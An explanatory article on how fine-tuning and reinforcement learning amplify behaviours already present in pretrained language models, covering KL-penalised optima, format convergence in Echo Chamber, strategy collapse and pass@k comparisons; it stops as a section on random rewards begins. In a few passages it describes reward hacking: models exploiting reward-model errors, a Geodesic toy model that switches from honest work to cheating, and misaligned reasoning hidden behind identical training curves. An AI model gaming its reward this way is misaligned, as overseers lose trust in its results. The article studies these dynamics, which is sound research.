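# Amplifying pre-existing behaviours in language models through fine-tuning, and the limits of steering outputs

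## Pretraining, fine-tuning and what it means to amplify a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) after any stretch of text. Developers first create a base model through pretraining, in which they adjust the network's weights so that it predicts the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. They then fine-tune the base model. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller or more specific signal, such as example answers, human ratings or automatic checks of whether a solution is right.

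Much of the effect of fine-tuning is to change how often a model produces behaviours it already learned in pretraining. Pretraining text contains politeness, flattery, refusals, careful proofs and insults, so a base model can produce all of them, some often and some almost never. Training amplifies a behaviour when it makes that behaviour more frequent or more pronounced. Developers use amplification to steer a model, which means moving its outputs towards behaviour they have chosen. They can also steer with prompts or by changing the network's internal activations. Training overshoots when the behaviour ends up stronger than the developer wanted, and spillover is a change in a trait that the training did not target.

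### A base model as a distribution over texts

The probability a base model gives a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities along that text. A base model is therefore a probability distribution over texts. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) starts from that description. For a fixed prompt, the model gives a distribution over responses, where $p_0(y)$ is the base model's probability of response $y$. Software produces an answer by sampling from this distribution token by token, and a second sample can be quite different.

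The most likely continuation of a question may not be an answer. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of the base version of GPT-3, which may continue "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as in an exam paper. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model first gives the correct name, George W. Bush, but it lacks a strong tendency to stop there, and the text goes on to the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

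In these terms, a behaviour is a set of responses, such as all those that flatter the user, and its probability is the total probability of those responses. Fine-tuning moves probability into or out of the set.

### Four training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. Each step raises the probability of the example's tokens and, since probabilities sum to one, lowers the combined probability of other continuations. The examples may come from human writers, a stronger model or the model's own filtered outputs.

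Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on responses it samples itself, so it needs no example responses. A reward function scores each response, and the training update makes high-scoring ones more likely. In RL from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. For mathematics and code, a program can do the scoring, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

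Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of RL that samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them. In the simplest form, each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. If correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and two out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25. The correct answers then have an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal.

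Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

Developers usually combine these methods. In Lambert's account, SFT comes first and sets the format, preference training mostly shapes style, and RL with checkable rewards then improves performance in domains such as mathematics.

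### What "pre-existing" can mean

The claim that fine-tuning amplified something the model "already had" is ambiguous, and the evidence for it depends on the meaning.

A behaviour may be visible in ordinary outputs. Anyone who samples a few dozen responses will see it.

A behaviour may instead be reachable, meaning that it is absent from ordinary outputs but appears when someone samples many times or finds the right prompt. Behaviour that developers have trained a model to avoid is often reachable. CSET notes that current fine-tuning does not remove harmful capabilities and only keeps the model from expressing them in most circumstances, and later training can make suppressed traits reappear. The usual measure of reach is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a single answer to some problem is right with probability $q$, at least one of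 $k$ independent answers is right with probability $1-(1-q)^k$. For $q = 1\%$, this probability is 1% with one sample and 63% with a hundred. When training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged at large $k$, it has probably made answers that were already reachable more common.

Or the behaviour may exist only as a representation inside the network. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 factual questions to three open-weight models, sampled 1,000 answers to each and added the true answer wherever it had not come up. They then trained a simple classifier, on other questions, to judge from the network's internal activations whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The classifier belongs to the researchers, so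 the result establishes that the information is recoverable from the activations. It does not establish that the model uses it when it writes. (And an answer with a probability of one in 100,000 would usually look just as absent after 1,000 draws.)

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model writes "wait" and tries another approach. They computed a direction in the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a base model. Adding this direction to the activations of a reasoning model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B increased backtracking, but adding it to the base model itself produced none. This suggests that the base model already had an ingredient of backtracking before fine-tuning, even though it did not backtrack. The experiment covered only one pair of models, and the direction was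 also active in many places where no backtracking followed, so it can only be part of the mechanism.

### How far a reward can lift a behaviour

For one common form of RL there is an exact answer, at least in the ideal case. RL that maximises reward and nothing else has a degenerate best solution, which is to put all probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they point out that even a perfect reward would lead to it, since the objective places no value on variety. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the base model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence

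$$D(p\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

is zero when the new distribution $p$ equals $p_0$ and grows as $p$ puts weight on responses that $p_0$ makes rare. Training then maximises the expected reward minus $b\,D(p\,\|\,p_0)$, where $b$ sets the price of departure. The optimum is

$$p^*(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,\exp(r(y)/b)}{Z},$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one.

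*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of the following proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(y)=b\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p_0(y)}+b\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective reduces it to $b\log Z-b\,D(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term does not depend on $p$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $p=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the unique best choice.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating. The base model is the prior, $\exp(r(y)/b)$ is the evidence, and the fine-tuned model is the posterior. A small $b$ corresponds to strong evidence. On this reading, RL reweights the distribution learned in pretraining, and two responses with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had in the base model.

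Suppose a behaviour starts at 5% and earns reward 1, while everything else earns 0. If $b = 0.5$, its weight becomes $0.05\times e^{2}\approx 0.37$ against 0.95 for the rest, so the behaviour makes up 28% of the total. If $b = 0.2$, the multiplier is $e^{5}\approx 148$ and the behaviour reaches 89%.

| Starting probability | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 28% | 89% | 99.9% |
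| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.73% | 13% | 96% |
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 0.0007% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

The odds of the rewarded behaviour rise by the same factor, $\exp(1/b)$, wherever they start. A factor of 148 turns the behaviour that starts at 5% from occasional to usual, but makes hardly any noticeable difference to the one-in-a-million behaviour. Reaching an even chance requires a $b$ of about 0.07 for the rare behaviour, against 0.34 for the one at 5%. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, derive the same relation for any two competing responses and note that a rare behaviour can seem to appear suddenly once its reward advantage outweighs its low starting probability. A jump in a benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that training created a new behaviour.

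The formula describes an endpoint, and real training may stop well short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) removed the penalty altogether and got similar performance from small mathematics models. RL drove the models in these experiments towards the format of a single pretraining dataset.

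Finite sampling matters most for rare behaviours, because RL can reward only what the model samples. A set of 100,000 responses has roughly a one-in-ten chance of containing a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses. The 0.015% in the table applies only if the model samples the behaviour during training.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. An update that makes answers warmer on one prompt will generally affect answers to others. This can help, since training that amplifies a behaviour on prompts where it was frequent may make it common on prompts where it was almost absent. It also causes spillover, and the formula does not predict which traits will change together. Finally, $r(y)$ is whatever the developer managed to measure. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is only a proxy for what people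 want, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

### Amplifying and teaching

Li and Liu separate capability elicitation, which makes accessible behaviours more likely, from capability creation, which changes what is accessible. They define access by what a model can produce within a given budget of sampling, search and training. A probability above zero is not enough, because the last step of a language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some tiny positive probability. The distinction is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the budget. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million is out of reach for someone who draws a hundred samples but within reach for a company that draws a billion. The harder cases are those where success requires a long run of individually unlikely steps, so that more sampling hardly helps and something else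 is needed, such as search or rewards for intermediate steps.

The amount of information the training had to supply also helps place a case on this scale. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, go through the training examples in order and count the bits needed to encode each label with the model as it stands just before it trains on that label. From the total they subtract the bits the finished model would need for the same number of fresh examples. The difference measures how much generally useful structure the model absorbed, and it is much smaller for eliciting than for teaching. In one of their experiments, first teaching a model multiplication in a different notation turned the same task from teaching into eliciting and cut the information required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

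Very little training can be enough to bring out a capability. *Bits That Count* describes cases in which a few bits from a single example unlock a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. So little training is unlikely to have created the whole skill, which suggests that the pretrained model already had part of it.

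The name of the method is not enough to determine whether fine-tuning amplified an existing behaviour or added a new one. SFT on another model's solutions can introduce responses that the base model would almost never sample, while RL with a strong KL penalty mostly changes the probabilities of responses the model already gives. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested this on mathematics. A base model wrote the text, and the researchers used signals from its reasoning-trained counterpart to decide when to steer the base model's activations towards a particular kind of reasoning step. This hybrid recovered about 76% of the performance gap between base and reasoning model for four RL-trained models, but 11% for four models trained by SFT on a stronger model's reasoning. The researchers conclude that RL mainly taught these models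 when to use mechanisms they already had, and that SFT installed new ones. However, the two groups of models came from different projects with different data, and low recovery could also mean that the steering method failed to capture a mechanism the base model did have.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In the 2023 paper *LIMA*, Chunting Zhou and colleagues put forward an early, strong form of the idea that fine-tuning only brings out what is already there. They turned a pretrained model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 example responses, and proposed that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", while alignment (here, training a model to serve users well) teaches it which formats to use. This became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert recalls that reinforcement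 learning from human feedback had a reputation at the time for being "just style transfer", and argues that this criticism applies less to later open models. For example, the direct preference optimization (DPO) stage of the Tülu 3 recipe improved mathematics, coding and instruction-following as well as chat.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They froze Llama 2 base models except for the final layer, which turns internal activations into token probabilities, and trained that layer to imitate the chat versions. This eliminated unsafe and toxic responses on their tests and recovered, on average, 58% of the chat models' gain in mathematics and 78% of their gain in truthfulness. In one example, the altered base model and the chat model both work out the cost of an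 order of pastries step by step, in much the same layout, but the altered model adds 204, 160 and 330 to get 894, while the chat model correctly gets 694.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to limit "superficial" to one layer. They look for the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task when given access to the pretrained model. The program may contain a prompt, some compressed training data or a small set of extra weights. A program of 4,358 bits, just over half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model's score on school mathematics problems to 72.2%. Without adaptation, the base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The program lengths they found are upper bounds, because shorter programs may exist.

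In this version, the hypothesis is a claim about how much information it takes to reach a given score. For the smaller SmolLM3 base model, mathematics performance levelled off only with programs of about 6 gigabytes. After the developers' own fine-tuning, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. That fine-tuning had included training data for the same benchmark, which may explain part of the drop in program length. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 78.4% with a program of 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs brought no substantial improvement, so the last part of the gain may take far more information than the first.

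## Models with known pretraining data: which pattern reinforcement learning strengthens

Researchers who fine-tune a published base model often cannot trace an amplified behaviour to the pretraining data, because the developer has not disclosed that data. Zhao and colleagues cite the Qwen models, which many RL studies use although their synthetic mathematics and code data remain secret. For *Echo Chamber*, they therefore pretrained their own models from scratch on open datasets whose answers come in formats a program can recognise. This let them count how many outputs used each dataset's format throughout RL.

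### Three ways of writing an answer

The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Almost all trained on two large collections of mathematical text, plus some mixture of three sets of questions with worked answers.

| Dataset | Size | Format of the answers | Model that wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | A Python function that opens with a copy of the question | GPT-3.5 |
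| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code between special tags, then a boxed result | Mixtral-8x7B |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary prose with a boxed result | Llama 3.1 405B |

The researchers then trained the models by RL on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of format. Their main algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which resembles GRPO but uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. They measured accuracy on GSM8K's separate test questions.

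### One format takes over

A 150M model trained on all three datasets answered in a mixture of formats at the start of RL. Within the first epoch (one pass through the questions), it was writing almost only TinyGSM functions. Its accuracy on a single answer, pass@1, also rose fastest during that epoch, so much of the early gain probably came from switching to the format in which the model was most often right.

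The format that was most common at the start of RL did not always dominate by the end. One 150M model, pretrained on TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times, began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. It also converged on TinyGSM within the first epoch. The researchers then doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data to eight passes. The new model started from a similar split, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but RL drove it almost entirely to OpenMathInstruct1. It ended up less accurate than the four-pass model and got worse towards the end of training. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode of RL. In most of their runs, the format with the highest accuracy after pretraining took over.

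Convergence made the model trained on all three datasets more consistent, but reduced the number of problems it could solve in at least one of 64 attempts. Its pass@64 declined slightly towards the end of training, while majority voting over the 64 answers improved by about 5% in the same run.

The KL penalty affected how completely the TinyGSM format displaced the others. With the default coefficient of 0.001, the other formats almost disappeared. With a coefficient of 0.01, TinyGSM still dominated, but the model gave some answers in prose. In this run at least, pass@1 (single-answer accuracy) ended up about the same with the higher coefficient, and pass@64 no longer fell.

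The results also depended on the algorithm. Like PPO, GRPO converged on one format, but less smoothly. In one run the model moved towards prose, then abruptly switched to TinyGSM, and accuracy dropped before it recovered. In expert iteration, the researchers sampled 64 answers per question and trained the original base model on the correct ones. Over three rounds, this shifted the formats only modestly and raised accuracy less than PPO did. A model whose pretraining included eight passes over TinyGSM reached 60% on GSM8K with PPO but stayed below 45% with expert iteration.

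### The selection equation

A simple equation describes how a rewarded trait spreads. Suppose a share $q$ of the model's answers has the trait, and these answers earn $D$ more reward on average than the rest. If the rest average $r$, the mean over all answers is $r+qD$, so answers with the trait beat the mean by $(1-q)D$. Now let the trait's share grow in proportion to its current size and to this advantage:

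$$\frac{dq}{dt}=q(1-q)D.$$

Here $t$ is training time, in units that absorb the learning rate. Growth is slow when the trait is rare, because RL has few examples to reinforce, and slow again when nearly every answer has the trait, because there is little left to beat. The log-odds behave more simply:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{1}{q(1-q)}\,\frac{dq}{dt}=D.$$

If $D$ is constant, the log-odds rise linearly and the odds grow by a factor of $\exp(Dt)$. The optimum under a KL penalty had the same form, with $1/b$ in place of $t$, so in this idealised picture, training for longer has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

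In the run that began at 62% and 28%, TinyGSM made up 28 of every 90 answers in the two main formats, or 31%, which gives log-odds of −0.80. With a constant advantage, its share of the two formats would change as follows.

| D × t | TinyGSM share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 4 | 96% |
| 5.4 | 99% |

Despite starting at a two-to-one disadvantage, TinyGSM draws level after about 15% of the time it needs to reach 99%, and it eventually reaches 99% for any positive $D$. The equation is therefore consistent with the reversal, but this is a weak test because $D$ can take any positive value. A stronger test would compute $D$ from the two formats' accuracies during training and check whether the log-odds rise at the predicted rate.

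The equation also assumes that RL strengthens or weakens a format as a unit. The KL optimum instead preserves the ratio between equally rewarded responses, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 in either format. An ideal learner would therefore eliminate the wrong answers and keep the right ones in both formats. If TinyGSM answers were right 60% of the time and OpenMathInstruct1 answers 40%, the final odds of TinyGSM to OpenMathInstruct1 would be $28\times0.6$ to $62\times0.4$, and OpenMathInstruct1 would still make up 60% of the answers in the two formats.

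The actual model ended up answering almost entirely in the TinyGSM format, so training must also have suppressed correct answers in the other format. This is probably because a small network learns to open every answer with the same line of code much more easily than it learns to avoid its own mistakes. Each reward then strengthens the whole format. The loss of correct answers in other formats could also explain the drop in pass@64. Expert iteration is closer to the ideal case because its first training set, before deduplication, contains each format in proportion to its share times its accuracy. That fits the modest shift in those runs.

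### Runs that the equation cannot explain

The equation with a constant $D$ does not fit the eight-pass model. TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start, so $D$ was positive and the TinyGSM share should have risen from the first update onwards. A different starting share would move the line up or down without reversing its slope.

The larger models' results are even harder to explain. The 150M model trained on all three datasets converged on TinyGSM, but a 1B model with the same pretraining data converged on prose, even though prose was its rarest format at the start and TinyGSM was more accurate. On the mixture with four passes of OpenMathInstruct1, the 150M model converged on TinyGSM and the 1B model on OpenMathInstruct1. In both cases the larger model finished more accurate than the smaller one.

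One explanation is that $D$ changes during training. The log-odds then depend on the sum of all past advantages:

$$\log\frac{q(t)}{1-q(t)}=\log\frac{q(0)}{1-q(0)}+\int_0^t D(s)\,ds.$$

Suppose TinyGSM starts 10 points ahead in accuracy and its lead shrinks at a steady rate. Its share grows until the other format catches up in accuracy, returns to its starting value after twice that time, and then keeps falling. Similarly, a comment on the essay *Physics of RL* suggests that RL may favour some of an AI's motivations because the reward they earn can improve more quickly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 1B models had more capacity to answer correctly in prose, while the small models may have relied on TinyGSM's simpler and more predictable code. If so, prose had more room to improve in the larger models.

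This explanation fits the eight-pass model less well, because its test accuracy fell as the OpenMathInstruct1 format took over. But the rewards came from GSM8K's training questions, and OpenMathInstruct1 derives partly from those questions. The model had gone through OpenMathInstruct1 eight times and TinyGSM, which derives from the same questions, only once. So it may have earned more reward in the OpenMathInstruct1 format during RL than its test accuracy would suggest. If so, $D$ was negative all along, and measuring each format's accuracy on the training questions would have shown this.

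### When the more common behaviour gets the larger update

The common format may also have benefited simply from being common. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores this with a model that chooses between a few options. Each option has an adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With plain gradient ascent on the average reward, each score changes in proportion to the option's probability times its advantage.

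For two options, the scores change by $q(1-q)D$ and $-q(1-q)D$. The log-odds are the difference between the scores, so they grow at a rate of $2q(1-q)D$, compared with $D$ in the selection equation. This greatly slows the growth of rare behaviours. A trait that starts at 1% takes about twice as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10% under the selection equation, but about eight times as long under the plain gradient.

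With three options, a common behaviour can even extend its lead over a better one. Consider three formats with shares of 62%, 28% and 10% and invented accuracies of 40%, 42% and 5%. The average reward is 0.371. The score of the most common format rises by $0.62\times0.029=0.018$ per unit of time, and the score of the most accurate one by $0.28\times0.049=0.014$. If the second accuracy is 55%, the average reward rises to 0.407, which is above the common format's accuracy, and the more accurate format starts gaining on the common one immediately.

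Extra passes over OpenMathInstruct1 may have narrowed the accuracy gap in this way, which would explain why two models with similar starting splits went in opposite directions. But the head start would only delay the shift to the better format, because Geodesic's model always reaches the option with the highest reward if training runs long enough. A head start also can't explain why the 1B model converged on its rarest format.

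The difference is clearest when two options have equal rewards. Under the selection equation, the ratio of their probabilities never changes. In Geodesic's model, both have the same advantage over a third, worse option, but the more common one gets the larger update, and its lead grows until it dominates. Geodesic calls this "rich-get-richer" dynamics. It could affect any trait that doesn't change the reward, such as a model's tone when it reasons about a bug.

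Chance has a similar effect, because real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with two equally good options at equal probability drifted towards one or the other depending on the first few samples. Small batches and high learning rates made the final results vary more. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, found something similar in a real language model. Sixty RL runs started from the same 2-billion-parameter Qwen model and used the same prompts in the same order, but each produced a somewhat different model. One claimed human-like feelings, while another wrote hyphenated nonsense. The comparison is loose because these models graded their own answers, so the reward could change along with the behaviour.

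Geodesic also considers a toy model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but can get the reward every time by cheating. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model first learns to do the work properly. With further training it switches to cheating, which still earns more reward. Starting with little cheating therefore protects the model only for a limited amount of RL. In another toy model, from *Physics of RL*, a greater variety of training tasks can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking reasoning.

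Training results may not reveal which pattern is growing. In another of Geodesic's simulations, the model has an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking that produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour elsewhere. Three runs with different starting mixtures had identical training curves, but only the run that began with mostly aligned thinking behaved well in new situations. Geodesic cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) that produced similar dynamics in language models deliberately built as mixtures of behaviours. Geodesic stresses that its toy models are not evidence that ordinary RL runs work this way.

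Several of these explanations often fit the same finished run, and they call for different remedies. A developer might change the grader if a bad trait earns more reward, but would do better to change the starting model if the trait was simply more common there to begin with. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper verifies the framework experimentally across several RL pipelines. Its main concern is misaligned traits, since developers who can identify the pressure behind such a trait can try to remove it.

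### When amplification is a matter of routing

So far, $D$ has been an average over all the questions. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, show that such an average can hide most of what RL does. They invented a form of arithmetic with eleven numbers, each replaced by a random symbol, so that their model could not rely on familiar calculations. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations on a starting value, and in others it had to find the starting value from the result.

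The researchers used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct two strategies. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, and backward reasoning starts from the result and undoes them. Either strategy can solve problems that ask for the result or for the starting value, but forward reasoning suits the former and backward reasoning the latter. One version of the model learned only forward reasoning, another only backward reasoning, and a third a random mixture of the two. All three solved about 80% of problems with two to five operations.

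The models' performance then diverged during RL on problems with six to nine operations. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, while the mixed model learned to use the suitable strategy for each kind of problem and reached at least 95% on both. The single-strategy models had no other strategy to switch to, and RL did not produce a new one in any of the experiments.

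In further runs, the researchers varied the share of problems that suited forward reasoning. When it was 50%, 75% or 90%, the model ended up using forward reasoning on about the same share of problems. In the 90% run, the overall share alone would suggest that RL had strongly amplified forward reasoning, although the model had only learned which problems suited it. The overall share is even more misleading in the 50% run, where it hardly changed while the model went from choosing at random to choosing well.

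The selection equation can handle this if it is applied to each kind of problem separately. For forward reasoning, $D$ is positive on one kind and negative on the other, so forward reasoning's share moves towards 100% on the first and 0% on the second. With a single average $D$, the equation would wrongly predict that forward reasoning approaches 100% in the 90% run. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that routing may also explain why reasoning models backtrack more after RL. The models may have learned to backtrack on the problems where it helps. Testing this would require counting backtracking separately for different kinds of problem, before and after training.

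The small models in *Echo Chamber* could presumably have used different formats for different questions, but they converged on one. GSM8K problems are similar, so a single format may have been best for nearly all of them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also made it easy to match a strategy to each problem, since the problem's wording shows which one suits it.

### Improvement within a pattern

Some of the gains in *Select and Improve* came from the mixed model making fewer mistakes after it chose the right strategy, although the choice itself contributed more. Zhao and colleagues found a comparable effect in a 150M model that they had pretrained on TinyGSM alone. RL raised its accuracy even though it had only one format to use. Its answers also came to follow TinyGSM's conventions more closely, down to the type of quotation marks around the copied question.

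Some of the improvement carried over to harder problems. After RL on GSM8K, a 1B model pretrained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 improved from 33.4% to 43.6% on the competition-style problems in MATH-500. A model pretrained without either OpenMathInstruct dataset improved only from 4.8% to 9.6%. OpenMathInstruct2 contains synthetic problems that resemble those in MATH-500, so RL helped most where pretraining had already covered similar material. GPT-4.5 classified most of the errors that RL corrected as misread questions or faulty logic, and fewer as arithmetic mistakes. On recent problems from the AIME, a harder competition, pass@1 hardly improved.

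### When too few strategies remain

The eight-pass model's late decline resembles a problem in much larger RL runs. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models on problems with automatically checkable answers. Accuracy improved steadily and then suddenly crashed with five training recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty. They attribute the crash to strategy collapse, in which RL concentrates on one way of solving a problem until the others become hard to reach.

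A strategy can be defined by how its answers respond to training. Two answers belong to the same strategy if an update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if both respond in nearly the same way to updates on other answers. This definition makes precise the idea that reinforcement learning strengthens a format as a unit. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, grouping answers this way produced groups that matched recognisably different solution methods.

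Under certain assumptions about the learning rate and the length of answers, Huang and colleagues prove that GRPO and two related algorithms will, with high probability, concentrate nearly all the probability for a question on a single strategy. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot always prevent this. If a strategy has share $q$ in the reference model and its reward is at least $\Delta$ higher than that of any other, its share under the penalty is at least $1-\varepsilon$ whenever

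$$\frac{\Delta}{b}\ \ge\ \log\frac{1-q}{q}+\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a strategy that starts at 31%, the right-hand side is 5.4 for a final share of 99%, the same distance as in the TinyGSM table. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.054 is enough. Keeping several strategies alive therefore takes a penalty that is large relative to the differences in reward, and such a penalty also slows down useful learning. (The threshold does not carry over directly to *Echo Chamber*, where the software applied the penalty to each token and rescaled the rewards.)

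It is less certain that concentration causes the crash. Huang and colleagues argue that high accuracy requires a minimum number of usable strategies, so a model that keeps losing them must eventually fail. But the mixed model in *Select and Improve* settled on one strategy for each kind of problem and still scored at least 95%, over runs of 500 to 1,000 training steps. It may have avoided a crash because it kept both strategies available across the whole set of problems.

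Huang and colleagues propose a remedy called Mesh Learning, which changes both the samples and the penalty. Another language model suggests several solution methods for each training question, and the model being trained attempts the question with each of them. An extra term in the training objective keeps any one method from growing much faster than the rest. Mesh Learning beat the standard recipes by up to 13.4 percentage points on Qwen models and 11.5 on Phi models.

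## Reasoning models compared with their base models, and the effect of random rewards

RL can make a model more reliable on typical problems and still reduce the number of problems it ever solves. The small mathematics models in *Echo Chamber* showed signs of this. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found it in public models with up to 32 billion parameters, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They conclude that RL with checkable rewards helps a model find solutions it could already produce, but does not add new ones.

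### Where the base model catches up

In their main comparison, Yue and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO, using correctness as the only reward. The tests used six mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2024, with up to 1,024 answers per problem. Yue and colleagues also compared models on programming and on mathematics with images, though most of those models had already had some fine-tuning before RL.

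The RL-trained models did better when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model was about 9% ahead at $k=128$.

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and followed both measures over time.

| GRPO steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
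|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the improvement on new problems and reduced coverage very little. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on new problems by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Over the same period, pass@1 on the training problems rose by 16.4 points, so much of the later training probably went into fitting those problems.

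The two measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a base model might have a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. After RL, that chance might rise to 60% for 70% of the problems but fall to one in 10,000 for the other 30%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 42% |
| 5 | 41% | 69% |
| 12 | 72% | 70% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 70% |
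| 10,000 | almost 100% | 89% |

Pass@1 averages the probability of success across problems, so large gains on most problems outweigh the losses on others. With 100 attempts, a model will almost always solve a problem whether its success rate per attempt is 10% or 60%, so gains of this kind barely change the score, while the losses can still lower it. The last row shows that the lost solutions have become rare but still occur.

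Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In one block of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. By contrast, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained with SFT on the outputs of R1, a stronger reasoning model, scored well above its base model at every $k$.

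### What many samples can and cannot reveal

Pass@k counts correct final answers, and some of those may be lucky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30, and the curves still crossed. They also read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems and found that the base model had produced at least one sound derivation for five of the six they could judge clearly. The programming results are harder to dismiss, because a program that passes a full set of tests is almost never a lucky guess.

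The evidence that RL adds few new solutions is stronger than the evidence that it removes old ones. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on MATH-500, and all six trained models scored slightly above the base model at $k=256$ (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). On new problems from the training collection, three of the six matched or narrowly beat the base model. How much coverage a model loses seems to depend on the algorithm and how long training lasts.

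A low pass@k also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average still has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. This matters for claims that RL created something new, because they usually rest on a base model's failure within a fixed number of attempts.

### Random and wrong rewards

If RL mostly makes existing behaviour more frequent, it might sometimes work without accurate rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with increasingly uninformative ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

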